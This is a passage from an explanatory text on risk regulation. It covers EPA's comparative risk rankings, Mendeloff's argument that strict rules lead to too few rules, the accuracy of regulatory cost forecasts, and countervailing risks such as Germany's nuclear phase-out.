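| Other indoor air pollution | 4 (tied) | 3,500 to 6,500 | Low | Low |
| Inactive hazardous waste sites | 8 | Just over 1,000 | High | High |
| Active hazardous waste sites | 13 | Probably under 100 | High | High |
| Leaking storage tanks | 19 | Under 1 | High | Not listed |

EPA's priorities followed public opinion more closely than the staff's estimates. This fits Breyer's complaint about random agendas, but EPA also had limited authority over some of the larger risks. OSHA was mainly responsible for workplaces, and EPA had no clear legal authority over indoor air, so a large risk could go unaddressed even if every agency did its job.

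These estimates are rough. The one for inactive waste sites extrapolates from 35 sites to about 25,000. Workplace exposure tied for first with an estimate of only 250 cases because that estimate covered just four of more than 20,000 substances, and the group used its judgment to account for the rest. The ranking of radon above waste sites is more reliable, since even the lowest radon estimate is nearly five times the one for inactive sites.

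A problem's rank also depended heavily on the kind of harm. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. Global warming ranked high for ecological and welfare damage but low for both kinds of health risk. The common air pollutants that EPA limits through national standards ranked 22nd for cancer but were among the few problems that ranked high on three lists or at least medium on all four.

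### A second opinion

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked EPA's outside scientific advisers, the Science Advisory Board, to check the work. In the board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), 39 experts praised the attempt but declined to repeat it. They objected that the list of 31 problems mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of exposed people. Their health panel doubted that the data could support an accurate ranking of health risks. It would say only that the evidence of high risk was firmest for outdoor air pollution, indoor air pollution, workplace chemicals and drinking water.

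The ecology panel was bolder, putting habitat destruction, species extinction, ozone depletion and climate change in its highest-risk group and oil spills and groundwater pollution in its lowest. The 1987 study had mostly left out habitat destruction and extinction because its categories followed EPA's existing programmes.

Reilly used the publication to start a national debate about whether Congress and EPA should set priorities this way. EPA Journal (1991), the agency's magazine, asked whether the science was good enough for it. The board's first recommendation was that EPA aim at "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which is a better target than the greatest risks.

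### Why the largest risk may not come first

Suppose a government has $20 million a year more to spend on two hazards, in steps of $10 million:

| Hazard | Deaths a year now | Deaths prevented by the first $10 million | Deaths prevented by the second $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 1 |

A ranking of risks puts A first, and spending all $20 million on A prevents four deaths a year. A ranking of measures starts with the first step against B, which costs $1 million per life, followed by the steps against A, which cost $5 million per life. Spending $10 million on each hazard prevents 12 deaths a year. Spending everything on B would prevent only 11, because its second step costs $10 million per life. This is another application of the rule of equal marginal costs, with spending that comes in large steps.

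In *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt makes the same point with three hazards and concludes that ranking risks is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing risk as much as possible. Ranking the measures for reducing risk takes much more information, though, because analysts have to know how well each measure works, what it costs and what new dangers it creates. Hammitt thought ranking risks could be a useful shortcut if the larger risks also tended to be cheaper to reduce.

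Morgenstern suspected that the first steps against large risks that EPA had neglected, such as research and public education, would often achieve a lot for their cost, though he had no analysis to prove it. The Harvard data give this view some support, because encouraging people to reduce radon in their homes was one of the cost-effective measures that nobody had adopted.

### Forty smaller versions

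EPA began introducing the method to the states in 1987, with pilot projects in Vermont, Washington and Colorado. A table by Gutenson in *Comparative Risk* lists 16 completed projects and 26 under way by April 1997. Gutenson worked in the EPA division that supported the projects. Most were in states and cities, and tribes ran a few. Minard, who directed a center for comparative risk at Vermont Law School, thought the method appealed to northeastern states because their budgets were shrinking while the public expected more environmental protection.

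Participants in the projects normally began by ranking risks to health, ecosystems and quality of life. They were then supposed to consider costs and politics and draw up a plan. EPA required the projects it funded to involve people outside government and consult the public widely, which its own national study had not done.

Ranking risks could be slow. In *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?*, Jones described a Maine committee of industry, environmental, community and government representatives that worked for three years. A subcommittee spent six months designing the ranking procedure, which the participants overhauled within three hours of starting to use it. Michigan moved much faster by leaving most of the technical work to scientists. California did one of the most thorough analyses but had not produced a ranking by the time Jones wrote.

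### New programmes, old budgets

Jones ran an institute that worked with these projects, so he had reason to report success. But he wrote that most of the projects abandoned the second phase, and that comparative risk projects typically lacked the political power to change existing priorities. In the best cases, Washington State and Seattle, leaders used their influence to adjust priorities afterwards, but money still did not move from a low risk to a high one.

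Later in the same article, Jones says agency resources shifted noticeably in numerous cases. His examples are new activities, and they don't show one program losing money to another. Ohio's governor put $500,000 into environmental education. In Norfolk, Virginia, a project to clean up the Elizabeth River led to an Army Corps of Engineers study and a wetland restoration. The river project had never considered spending the money on anything except the river.

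Gutenson's list of achievements also suggests that ranking was much better at starting programmes than at shrinking them. Vermont and Hawaii started indoor air programmes, and Hawaii began testing children for lead. She credits Washington's project with helping to produce several laws, including the state's Clean Air Act of 1991. These are real results, and indoor air was the kind of large, neglected risk that EPA's staff had identified.

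The evidence from EPA's own budget is harder to interpret. Gutenson reported that higher-risk areas accounted for 18 percent of the budget EPA proposed for 1993 and about 30 percent of the one for 1994. These were proposals rather than spending, and she did not claim that the rankings had caused the change. She asked who or what decided EPA's budget, and answered that the agency had no overriding process for setting priorities. Her former boss compared its budgeting to rowing a boat, because everyone faced backwards. Each year the staff took the previous budget and asked what would happen with 5 percent more or less.

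Morgenstern had described most of the obstacles in 1987. EPA administered nine major statutes, many with detailed duties and deadlines, and lacked the resources to meet them all. Congress did not accept work on a more serious problem as an excuse for missing a deadline. Different committees oversaw different laws, and outside groups usually cared about one programme at a time. A family living near a waste site wanted that site cleaned up, even if another had a higher score. Older programmes also had loyal staff and years of data to help defend their budgets. GAO, Congress's auditing office, likewise concluded that the statutes left EPA little flexibility to set priorities by risk.

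Much of the money spent on environmental protection was never under EPA's control. The Science Advisory Board put public and private spending at about $100 billion a year, and EPA's budget was a small part of that. Jones pointed out that the clean-up of a waste site depends on the companies liable for it, and that the law provides no way to compare the site with a hazard those companies did not cause.

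Some projects worked around these obstacles. In northeast Ohio, participants looked for problems on which no existing agency was taking the lead, so they didn't have to take anything away from anyone. This is a sensible way to deal with neglected risks, but it doesn't stop agencies from trying to remove the last part of other risks.

### Whose values?

Paterson and Andrews observed that most criticism of comparative risk concerned its inability to capture everything the public values in environmental protection. Hammitt gives an example of what a count of expected deaths can miss. In one community, each of 1,000 people faces a one-in-1,000 chance of death. In another, two people each face a one-in-two chance and the other 998 are safe. Both communities expect one death, so they rank equally by that measure, although the second distribution of risk is far less fair.

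Donald Hornstein, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, attacked the method on these grounds in *Reclaiming Environmental Law* (1992). He argued that anyone who ranks hazards by expected harm is already taking a position on fairness, however technical the ranking looks. The Science Advisory Board had conceded much of this, writing that subjective values always would, and should, influence rankings of risk.

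It is harder to tell how much such values would change the order. Hammitt cites a national survey by Maureen Cropper and Uma Subramanian that asked people to choose between lifesaving programmes. The median respondent would prefer reducing radon in homes to a workplace smoking ban, or to a pesticide ban on fruit, only if the radon programme saved twice as many lives. If people likewise gave lives saved from radon half the weight of those saved at waste sites, radon would still rank higher on EPA's estimates. But for some pairs of programmes, as many as 30 to 40 percent of respondents would choose one over another that saved 20 to 100 times as many lives, and a democratic government can't dismiss all of those preferences as ignorance.

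State projects tried to answer the objection by letting citizens help with the ranking. In Vermont, the ranking differed noticeably from the results of an earlier public poll. Jones took this as evidence that the process changes people's minds, but the evidence is weak because the general public answered the poll, while a committee made the ranking. He also said that interviews in several states suggested a similar change among participants, but that people who only saw the results might not change their views. If they don't, publishing a ranking will do little to break Breyer's vicious circle.

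### Categories and causes

The choice of categories can hide the worst cases. EPA's estimate of about 1,000 cancers a year from 25,000 inactive waste sites is equivalent to one case per site every 25 years, which makes a typical site look unimportant. But if 250 of those sites caused half the cancers, they would cause an average of two each per year. The cancer group noted that individual risks at waste sites could be very high but had no estimate of how many people faced them. Ranking measures rather than risks avoids much of this problem, because cleaning up the worst 250 sites can be listed separately from cleaning up the rest.

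*Worst things first?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) collects papers from a 1992 conference that compared EPA's approach with three alternatives. Barry Commoner argued for preventing pollution at its source, Robert Bullard for environmental justice, and Nicholas Ashford for technological innovation. Hornstein also wanted environmental law to pay more attention to the causes of pollution.

Pesticides show why a list of existing risks can undervalue prevention. The cancer group estimated about 6,000 cases a year from residues on food and, under a separate heading, about 100 from applying pesticides. Runoff from fields came under a third heading, mainly as ecological damage. Farming methods that needed fewer pesticides would reduce all three risks, but the ranking had no entry for the combined benefit.

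This is a good argument against ranking risks one by one, but a weaker one against ranking measures. Prevention also costs money, so somebody has to decide which preventive measures to fund first, and an analyst can count all the harms a new farming method would prevent. The Science Advisory Board recommended both setting priorities by risk and preferring prevention. Ashford's alternative is harder to rank because nobody can estimate the cost-effectiveness of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

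### What is left of the method

By 1997 the practitioners had largely given up on the original aim. A meeting of project managers agreed that most projects weren't trying to shift resources from one programme to another. Jones proposed defining comparative risk as a dialogue between people who have information about the environment and people who make decisions. New Jersey, one of the last states to finish, published its results in 2003.

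Ranking has lasted better within single programmes. EPA already had its Hazard Ranking System in 1987 and still uses it to help decide which waste sites go on the national clean-up list. Since 2016 the Toxic Substances Control Act has required the agency to sort existing chemicals into high and low priorities, and in December 2024 EPA gave high priority to five, including vinyl chloride. These systems can direct attention to a worse site or a more dangerous chemical, but they can't show whether the money would do more good if spent on radon.

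Britain's National Risk Register, updated in 2025, compares a broader range of risks. It places accidents, attacks, diseases and natural disasters on one chart by their likelihood and impact. It is meant to help people prepare for emergencies, and like *Unfinished Business* it compares the size of the risks but not the cost of reducing them.

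## Do agencies also regulate too little?

The state and city rankings did more to start work on neglected risks than to shrink older programmes. In a 1981 article, *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, John Mendeloff, a policy analyst at the University of California, San Diego, argued that federal agencies wrote few rules on toxic substances partly because they made each one so strict. He returned to the argument in a book about OSHA, *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988).

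Mendeloff usually used "overregulation" to mean what Breyer later called tunnel vision. Underregulation means stopping short of a step whose benefits would exceed its costs, or never regulating a hazard at all. An agency can overregulate one chemical and underregulate another.

### How strict rules could lead to few rules

Mendeloff compared issuing one standard a year that cuts exposure by 95 percent with issuing five that each cut it by half. Suppose five chemicals each kill 100 workers a year and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. For each chemical, a 95 percent cut costs $500 million a year and a 50 percent cut costs $50 million. The strict standard would prevent 95 deaths at about $5.3 million each. The five milder standards would prevent 250 deaths at $1 million each, for half the total cost.

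OSHA's standards were often expensive for each death they averted. Mendeloff cited estimates by John Morrall and Ivy Broder of $20.2 million per cancer death averted for arsenic and $18.9 million for benzene. These are averages over whole standards. The acrylonitrile standard cut exposure from 20 parts per million to 2 at an average of $3.5 million per death averted, but Mendeloff thought the step from 3 to 2 probably cost at least twice as much per death.

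High costs give companies a reason to fight strict limits. Until the Reagan administration, OSHA typically sought the strictest limit that would hold up in court, and it needed "substantial evidence" to defend that limit before judges and White House reviewers. Gathering the evidence took time and staff that OSHA could have used on other chemicals.

A strict statute can cause delay even before anybody sues. The Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", regardless of cost, which for a carcinogen might mean allowing no exposure. EPA took almost three years to set a standard for vinyl chloride after scientists found that it caused cancer in people. According to the account Mendeloff cited, EPA did not want to flout the law or close the industries involved.

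Mendeloff also suspected that politics sets a rough limit on total spending on regulation. Many people who would accept spending $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers would balk at spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, though both come to $10 million per cancer. Anyone who expects a new rule to be far too strict may also reasonably prefer no rule. Mendeloff therefore counted the lost benefits of rules that nobody wrote as part of the cost of overregulation.

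### OSHA's record

By 1981 OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them through a single rule that set no exposure limits. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which researches workplace dangers, had recommended more than 30 new or tighter limits that OSHA had not acted on. By a later count, OSHA issued only 24 health rules for specific substances in its first 17 years. This is good evidence that OSHA was slow, but the number of chemicals awaiting rules doesn't show how many deaths those rules would prevent, since some of the chemicals may endanger very few workers.

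The record of lawsuits also fits the argument. When Mendeloff wrote, industry had challenged every major OSHA rule except the acrylonitrile standard, which OSHA had not pushed to the limits of technical feasibility. That is only one case, though, and a union may also sue over a milder rule. Mendeloff expected fewer suits of that kind because unions and environmental groups had less money for lawyers than industry did.

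Benzene is harder to interpret. The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit of 1 part per million in 1980, and OSHA did not put the same limit into force until 1987. By then, according to Graham, risk assessors had estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit carried a leukemia risk of more than one in 1,000. The strictness of the new limit had helped provoke the lawsuit, but even a limit of 5 parts per million would have required a finding of significant risk, which OSHA had failed to make.

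In 1989 OSHA tried something close to Mendeloff's proposal when it set new or tighter limits for 376 substances in one rule. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, substance by substance, that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible. So being willing to regulate more chemicals less strictly isn't enough if the law requires an agency to make a full case for each one.

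Mendeloff hoped for a political bargain in which Congress would relax the demand for strictness and double or triple the budgets for writing standards. He put the extra cost at at most $100 million for OSHA and EPA's toxic substances work combined. But he saw why both sides might refuse. Companies could simply oppose the new rules. Unions would give up strong statutory language, which is hard to win back, for a budget that Congress could cut the following year.

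### The asbestos ban

EPA's ban on asbestos is the best-known example of a strict rule that failed. In 1989 EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban nearly all asbestos products in stages. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in 1991. At the time, the act required EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, and the court held that EPA had not properly considered measures less strict than a ban. EPA completed no other ban of an existing chemical under that part of the act before Congress rewrote it in 2016 and removed the requirement.

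This is close to what Mendeloff predicted. The ruling removed cheap protections, such as the ban on asbestos brake blocks, along with expensive ones. But it did less harm than one might expect from the long gap, because many manufacturers were already giving up asbestos.

EPA tried again in 2024, banning the remaining uses of chrysotile, the one type of asbestos still in commercial use. Chemical industry groups challenged the ban for going too far, while unions and public health groups challenged it for not going far enough. On November 19, 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because no petitioner had standing, the legal right to bring the case. The court therefore left the ban in place without deciding whether it was justified.

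Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, noted that EPA's ban was the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. He added that "legacy" asbestos, left over from past uses, remains unregulated. Other federal rules do cover some of it, for example when contractors demolish a building. Old insulation seems likely to endanger more people now than the last few industrial uses did, in which case EPA addressed the smaller risk first.

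Two months earlier the same court had thrown out another EPA rule, on the solvent methylene chloride. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026) reported that the judges also rejected EPA's finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk. The rule had banned 40 of 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Steven Jones, 2026), and the court struck down the controls along with the bans. Strict rules are still vulnerable in court, but these two cases ended differently partly because of who could prove the right to sue.

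### Do rules cost what agencies predict?

Mendeloff's argument depends on strict rules being expensive, and the cost figures he used were forecasts. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs*, Ackerman (2006) argued that such forecasts are usually too high. In 1974, OSHA's consultants predicted that a workplace limit on vinyl chloride would cost about $1 billion. The actual cost was about a quarter of that, because industry quickly found cheaper ways to comply.

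Agencies may overestimate the cost of a rule because they get much of their cost data from the companies they regulate, which want to discourage strict rules, and because analysts often assume that technology will not improve. Graham thought some companies also had reason to understate costs. A company that can comply cheaply may do so to get the agency to burden its competitors, and firms that sell safety equipment have reason to promise low prices. He wrote that the worst overestimates dated from decades earlier, before agencies had much practice.

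Ackerman cited a 1997 study by Hodges in which forecasters overestimated the cost of environmental rules in 11 of 12 cases. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules.

OMB reached a less favorable conclusion in 2005 by comparing something different. For 47 rules, it asked whether agencies had correctly predicted the ratio of benefits to costs. Winston Harrington then reviewed 61 rules in the same way in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006). An overestimated cost means that a rule turned out better than expected, while an overestimated ratio means that it turned out worse, so the table puts the results in common terms:

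| Comparison | What analysts had predicted | Better than predicted | About as predicted | Worse than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 28 rules | Cost | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| OMB, 47 rules | Benefit-cost ratio | 14 | 11 | 22 |
| OMB's 13 OSHA rules | Benefit-cost ratio | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| OMB's 34 other rules | Benefit-cost ratio | 14 | 9 | 11 |
| Harrington, 61 rules | Benefit-cost ratio | 24 | 16 | 21 |

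Ackerman pointed out that all of the pessimism in OMB's sample came from OSHA. He also calculated that a sample at least as lopsided as OMB's would occur 19 percent of the time even if agencies had no bias, compared with less than 1 percent for the 28 cost forecasts. But neither sample was random, so these percentages are weak evidence. For six of the 13 OSHA rules, OMB relied on a 2004 article by Seong and the same John Mendeloff, who found that OSHA tended to overestimate benefits, partly because it assumed every employer would comply.

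That assumption can make a cost forecast wrong without changing the cost per life saved. Suppose OSHA expects a rule to cost $100 million and save 20 lives, but only half the firms comply. If the rule then costs $50 million and saves 10 lives, the forecast was twice the actual cost, but the cost per life saved is still $5 million. The vinyl chloride rule was different because the technology became cheaper.

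There is therefore good evidence that agencies overstate costs, but not that their analyses are biased against regulation. Even if OSHA overstated the cost of the arsenic standard as badly as it did for vinyl chloride, the cost per death prevented would fall only from $20.2 million to about $5 million. That was the top of the range Mendeloff gave for the extra pay workers demanded in risky jobs, per accidental death.

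All of these comparisons depend on guessing what would have happened without the rule. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, which examined 34 outcomes of 24 rules, describes this as the hardest part of the work. The comparisons also leave out the forecasting errors that would cause underregulation, because when an agency drops a rule over a cost forecast that was too high, nobody learns the actual cost.

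### Do the benefits exceed the costs overall?

OMB's accounts are much more favorable to regulation than Morrall's table. Graham reported that 134 major rules from 1992 to 2006 had at least some estimates of both benefits and costs. Their total benefits were more than four times their total costs, and benefits exceeded costs in every year. From 2001 to 2006, rules from EPA's clean-air office accounted for most of the benefits.

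The totals depend heavily on a few large rules. For the ten years to September 2002, OMB estimated annual benefits of $146 billion to $230 billion and costs of about $37 billion to $43 billion. A year later, its estimate of benefits had fallen to $62 billion to $168 billion, though costs had hardly changed. Public Citizen's *Comments to the 2004 Draft Report to Congress* (2004) explained that the acid rain rule, worth about $80 billion a year, had dropped out of the ten-year window. The rule was still cutting pollution, so the lower figure is not evidence against regulation. But much of the surplus came from cleaner air, which is why EPA's 2026 decision to stop putting a dollar value on some of those benefits matters so much.

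Hahn and Malik, in *Is Regulation Good for You?*, doubted the accounts because OMB largely accepted the agencies' own numbers. By those numbers, benefits exceeded costs for 68 of 85 rules (80 percent). OMB left out another 34 major rules because it lacked estimates of their benefits or costs. If none of those 34 had benefits greater than their costs, the share would fall to 57 percent.

Hahn and Malik defended counting missing benefits as zero partly because it would push agencies to produce estimates. The assumption is unrealistic, for the reasons Parker gave, and Hahn and Malik accepted that some of these rules might pass a broader test. They also surveyed 31 experts, including former heads of OIRA and fellows of Hahn's own research center. On average, the experts guessed that only 36 percent of major health, safety and environmental rules from 1993 to 2002 would pass a test based on quantifiable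 benefits and costs. Their opinion is useful but much weaker evidence than an independent analysis of a random sample, which Hahn and Malik said they would have preferred.

Rules can have a large combined net benefit even if most of them fail a cost-benefit test. If one rule has a net benefit of $80 billion and 20 others each have a net cost of $1 billion, the total net benefit is still $60 billion, though 20 of the 21 rules were mistakes. Similarly, a single rule can have a net benefit overall even if its costs exceed its benefits in some places. Hahn and Malik gave the example of EPA's limit on arsenic in drinking water, which may have done very little for health in small rural systems at a high cost.

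Most rules don't appear in these accounts. McLaughlin and Mulligan (2020) reported in *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* that only 137 of 36,255 final rules from 2007 to 2016, or 0.4 percent, had dollar estimates of both benefits and costs. Many final rules are routine and hardly need such an analysis, but McLaughlin and Mulligan argued that important ones also go without one. Their example was a 2016 restriction on short-term health insurance, which officials classified as not economically significant and White House economists later estimated to cost $13 billion a year.

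### The hazards without a rule

Suppose an agency regulates two chemicals at $20 million per life saved and ignores eight others that it could control for $1 million per life. A table of its rules would show only the two expensive ones and omit the other eight, where most of the avoidable deaths might be. A critic could therefore conclude from the table that the agency does too much, and a defender could conclude from the large benefits of another agency's rules that regulation works well, without either of them considering the eight unregulated chemicals.

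An agency can therefore make some rules too strict and still regulate too few hazards. Relaxing its strictest rules would fix only the first problem. To fix the second, it would have to put the money and staff saved into new rules. Those rules would achieve less if the agency had already dealt with the worst hazards, as Mendeloff thought the Reagan administration might believe. He admitted that nobody knew whether the agency had, and that his evidence that strict rules had led to many deaths elsewhere was much weaker than the logic of the argument.

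Answering this question would require rough estimates of the costs and benefits of regulating hazards that no agency regulates. The Harvard data include a few, such as one for a standard on electric power work that OSHA had not adopted, but they cover only measures that somebody had already analyzed. Mendeloff counted several hundred substances that caused cancer in animals, and for most of them nobody had estimated what even a 50 percent cut in exposure would cost or how many people it would save.

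## Can a safety measure cost more lives than it saves?

Safety rules can endanger people as well as protect them. American safety requirements once led manufacturers to treat children's pajamas with a flame retardant called Tris, which protected the children from fire but raised their risk of some cancers. The added cancer risk is an example of a countervailing risk, a new or larger danger that comes from a measure meant to reduce another.

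John Graham and the law professor Jonathan Wiener edited the standard work on the subject, *Risk versus Risk* (1995). Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, reproduce its classification of countervailing risks. The type depends on whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one, and whether it falls on the same people:

| Type | Same kind of harm? | Same people? | Example | Estimated toll |
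|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Yes | Yes | Airport security that led travelers to drive instead | 129 road deaths in three months |
| Risk substitution | No | Yes | Hospital treatment that injures patients | One death per 190 hospital stays |
| Risk transfer | Yes | No | Sewage rules that pushed towns towards burning the waste | Two cancer deaths a year |
| Risk transformation | No | No | Nuclear closures in Germany that led to more coal burning | About 480 to 1,100 deaths a year |

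Airport security measures introduced after the attacks of September 2001 made flying less convenient, so some people drove instead. A study by Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, cited in *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017), estimated that this led to 129 extra road deaths in the last quarter of 2002. These deaths offset the measures' benefit only if death on a journey counts as one kind of harm, whether a hijacker or a car crash causes it. At 129 deaths a quarter, the extra driving would take almost six years to kill as many people as the attacks did, so the measures could have saved lives overall if they prevented even one comparable attack in that time.

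The hospital figure comes from a study that found injuries from treatment in 3.7 percent of hospital stays, and 14 percent of those injuries were fatal. Hospitals are still worth having because many patients would be worse off without treatment. The Fukushima evacuation also replaced one risk with another, but it caused more deaths than it prevented.

The sewage rules Breyer describes are the most lopsided of the four cases. According to figures in Zubler's review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, they would cause two cancer deaths a year to save one life every five years. The case is a transfer if the lives saved would also have been lost to cancer, because the old disposal methods did not endanger most of the people who breathe an incinerator's smoke.

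Both numbers are forecasts, and the larger one depends on how many towns would switch to burning their sludge. If only a tenth of the expected incineration happened, the rules would cause as many deaths as they prevented. EPA also regulates air pollution, so it could have limited the smoke instead of giving up the sludge rules, an option that an agency responsible for a single hazard might not have had.

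### Closing Germany's reactors

Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

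Germany's nuclear closures raised output from fuel-burning plants by 15 percent, imports by 37 percent and wholesale prices by 4 percent, which cost consumers about $1.6 billion a year, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*. A 2019 version of the study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. That version's total cost estimate of $12.2 billion a year was well above the range published in 2022. The lower 2022 range may reflect fewer estimated deaths, a lower value for each one, or both.

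*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* also uses hourly data but gives a lower estimate. It attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, or about 480 a year, to a policy whose purpose was safety.

These deaths have to be compared with those the closures prevented. Suppose a serious nuclear accident would kill 10,000 people. At 1,100 pollution deaths a year, the closures would have to prevent one such accident about every nine years to save as many lives as they took. At 480 deaths a year, they would have to prevent one about every 21 years. All the world's reactors together have had two accidents of the highest severity, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. An accident does other damage too, including the loss of homes and land, but Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate its risk or cost to think the closures worthwhile.

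*German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* defends the policy. It argues that the closures sped up investment in renewable energy, which made clean technology cheaper around the world, so they should not be blamed for higher carbon emissions. That may be right about carbon in the long run, but the article accepts that emissions from coal plants stayed high for some time, and cheaper solar panels later could not prevent the deaths that the smoke caused in those years.

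The article also treats nuclear power as a question of which risks people are willing to accept, and notes that 82 percent of Germans supported the phase-out after Fukushima. A country is entitled to give up more to avoid a danger its people especially dread. This defence of the phase-out would be stronger if voters had known they were accepting hundreds of deaths a year from air pollution in exchange.

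### Who looks for side effects?

American courts have sometimes made agencies consider countervailing risks. Ozone near the ground damages the lungs, but it also blocks some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. When EPA tightened its ozone standard, it argued that the Clean Air Act allowed it to consider only the harm that ozone does. In 1999 a federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Stephen Williams called it "bizarre" that a law meant to improve health would make EPA ignore half of a substance's effects on health. EPA then studied the effects of the extra ultraviolet light and decided that the harm would be negligible compared with the benefits of cleaner air. The economists Randall Lutter and Howard Gruenspecht thought EPA had given the evidence of harm too little weight.

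Williams also wrote the opinion in a 1992 case about fuel economy. He held that NHTSA had not properly considered whether a standard of 27.5 miles per gallon would cause deaths by making large, safer cars harder to buy. Judge Abner Mikva dissented because he thought the agency had considered this danger and reasonably rejected it. The 1991 asbestos ruling raised a similar issue. The court threw out EPA's ban partly because the agency had not examined how toxic the substitutes were.

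Rascoff and Revesz don't object to any of this in principle, but they argue that people who look for side harms rarely look for side benefits, which are reductions in risks other than the one a measure mainly targets. They attribute this bias to the method's history. The method developed around two political victories for opponents of regulation, Reagan's election in 1980 and the Republican win in Congress in 1994, and other scholars and judges later adopted it without correcting the bias.

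Rascoff and Revesz's most striking example is the limit on carbon monoxide from cars, which was meant to clean the air. By 1989 a new car's engine gave off less than a sixtieth as much carbon monoxide when idling as a 1967 model, so it was much less likely to kill someone in a closed garage. Accidental deaths of this kind fell by half. Rascoff and Revesz put the lives saved from accidents and suicides at 25,000 a year. That can't be right, because only about 30,000 Americans a year were dying by suicide by any method. They probably meant about 2,500. That would still be roughly five to twelve times the 212 to 551 lives a year expected from cleaner air, though some people who could no longer use a car may have killed themselves in another way.

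They also cite an estimate by Burtraw and colleagues that a carbon tax of $25 a ton would lead power plants to burn less coal, and that the resulting fall in other pollutants would be worth $13 to $14 for each ton of carbon. Leaving this out would make the tax look much worse than it is.

Graham and Wiener had anticipated the objection. They thought side harms were more common than side benefits, because organized groups persuade officials to shift risks onto people who take no part in the decision. They expected an official who noticed a side benefit to ask the people who stood to gain for their support, or to scale back the measure so that those people didn't benefit without giving anything in return.

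Rascoff and Revesz replied that this could explain only transfers and transformations, since few groups would lobby to replace one danger to themselves with another. They also saw no reason for an official to make an effort to stop strangers from benefiting. A group that wants a rule will usually advertise the rule's side benefits, because they attract allies. The reply convincingly removes the main reason to assume that side benefits are rarer than side harms, though it doesn't show that they are equally common.

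Graham later answered the broader charge that economic analysis only weakens regulation. He wrote that during his years in the White House it had also helped protect and advance lifesaving rules, citing diesel exhaust and coal plants as examples. His account is good evidence that a reviewer can use the analysis to support a rule, but it doesn't show how often reviewers look for side benefits an agency has missed.

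By 2017 some critics were complaining that agencies counted side benefits too generously. Broughel and Viscusi list this practice among the reasons EPA's estimates of benefits may be too high. A critic can fairly object that a particular side benefit is uncertain or that an agency has counted it twice. But anyone who counts the road deaths from smaller cars can't consistently refuse to count the lives that a rule saves as a side effect.

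### Deaths from lost income

Even a measure with no harmful side effects costs money, and some economists argue that this cost also causes deaths. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the argument in a 1980 article, "Richer Is Safer". People with more money can buy better food, housing, medical care and cars. If a rule raises prices or lowers wages, people buy less of these things, and a few die who would otherwise have lived.

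In 1990 Ralph Keeney, a decision scientist, used data on income and death rates to estimate that every $7.25 million of regulatory cost in 1980 dollars (about $14.7 million in 1999 dollars) would cause one death. Breyer called the estimate conservative in his book. But Keeney's data described neighborhoods rather than individuals, and people in richer neighborhoods may live longer for reasons unrelated to money. In 1997 he repeated the work with data on individuals and got $5 million to $14 million per death in 1991 dollars, depending on who paid.

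Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, made the estimate from what people choose to spend on their own safety, without comparing the death rates of rich and poor people. A sensible person keeps spending until the next dollar of safety is no longer worth a dollar to her. If the VSL is $10 million, the last $10 million that a large group of such people spend on safety prevents one death among them.

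If these people spend 10 cents of each extra dollar of income on their own safety, a rule that costs them $100 million will cut that spending by $10 million, and one more of them will die. In general, if V is the VSL and m is the share of an extra dollar that people spend on their own safety, a cost of C causes mC/V deaths, or one death for every V/m of cost. In this example, V/m is $10 million divided by 0.1, or $100 million.

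By this formula, a rule that costs $100 million per life saved doesn't reduce deaths, because its cost causes as many deaths as the rule prevents. At $50 million per life, the cost causes half as many deaths as the rule prevents, so the rule really costs $100 million per net life saved. At $10 million per life, the correction only raises the cost to about $11 million. Rules that cost between $10 million and $100 million per life would fail a cost-benefit test based on this VSL, but they would still prevent more deaths than they caused. Lost income is therefore a reason to reject only rules that cost $100 million or more per life.

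Viscusi also pointed out that people may take less care when the government protects them. Parents might leave medicine on the kitchen counter because the bottle has a child-resistant cap. The formula leaves out this loss, which is separate from lost income. Rascoff and Revesz answered that a safety cap could just as easily remind parents that medicine is dangerous. They added that if seat belts lead drivers to go a little faster, the drivers gain time, though they may endanger other people on the road.

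### How much cost causes one death?

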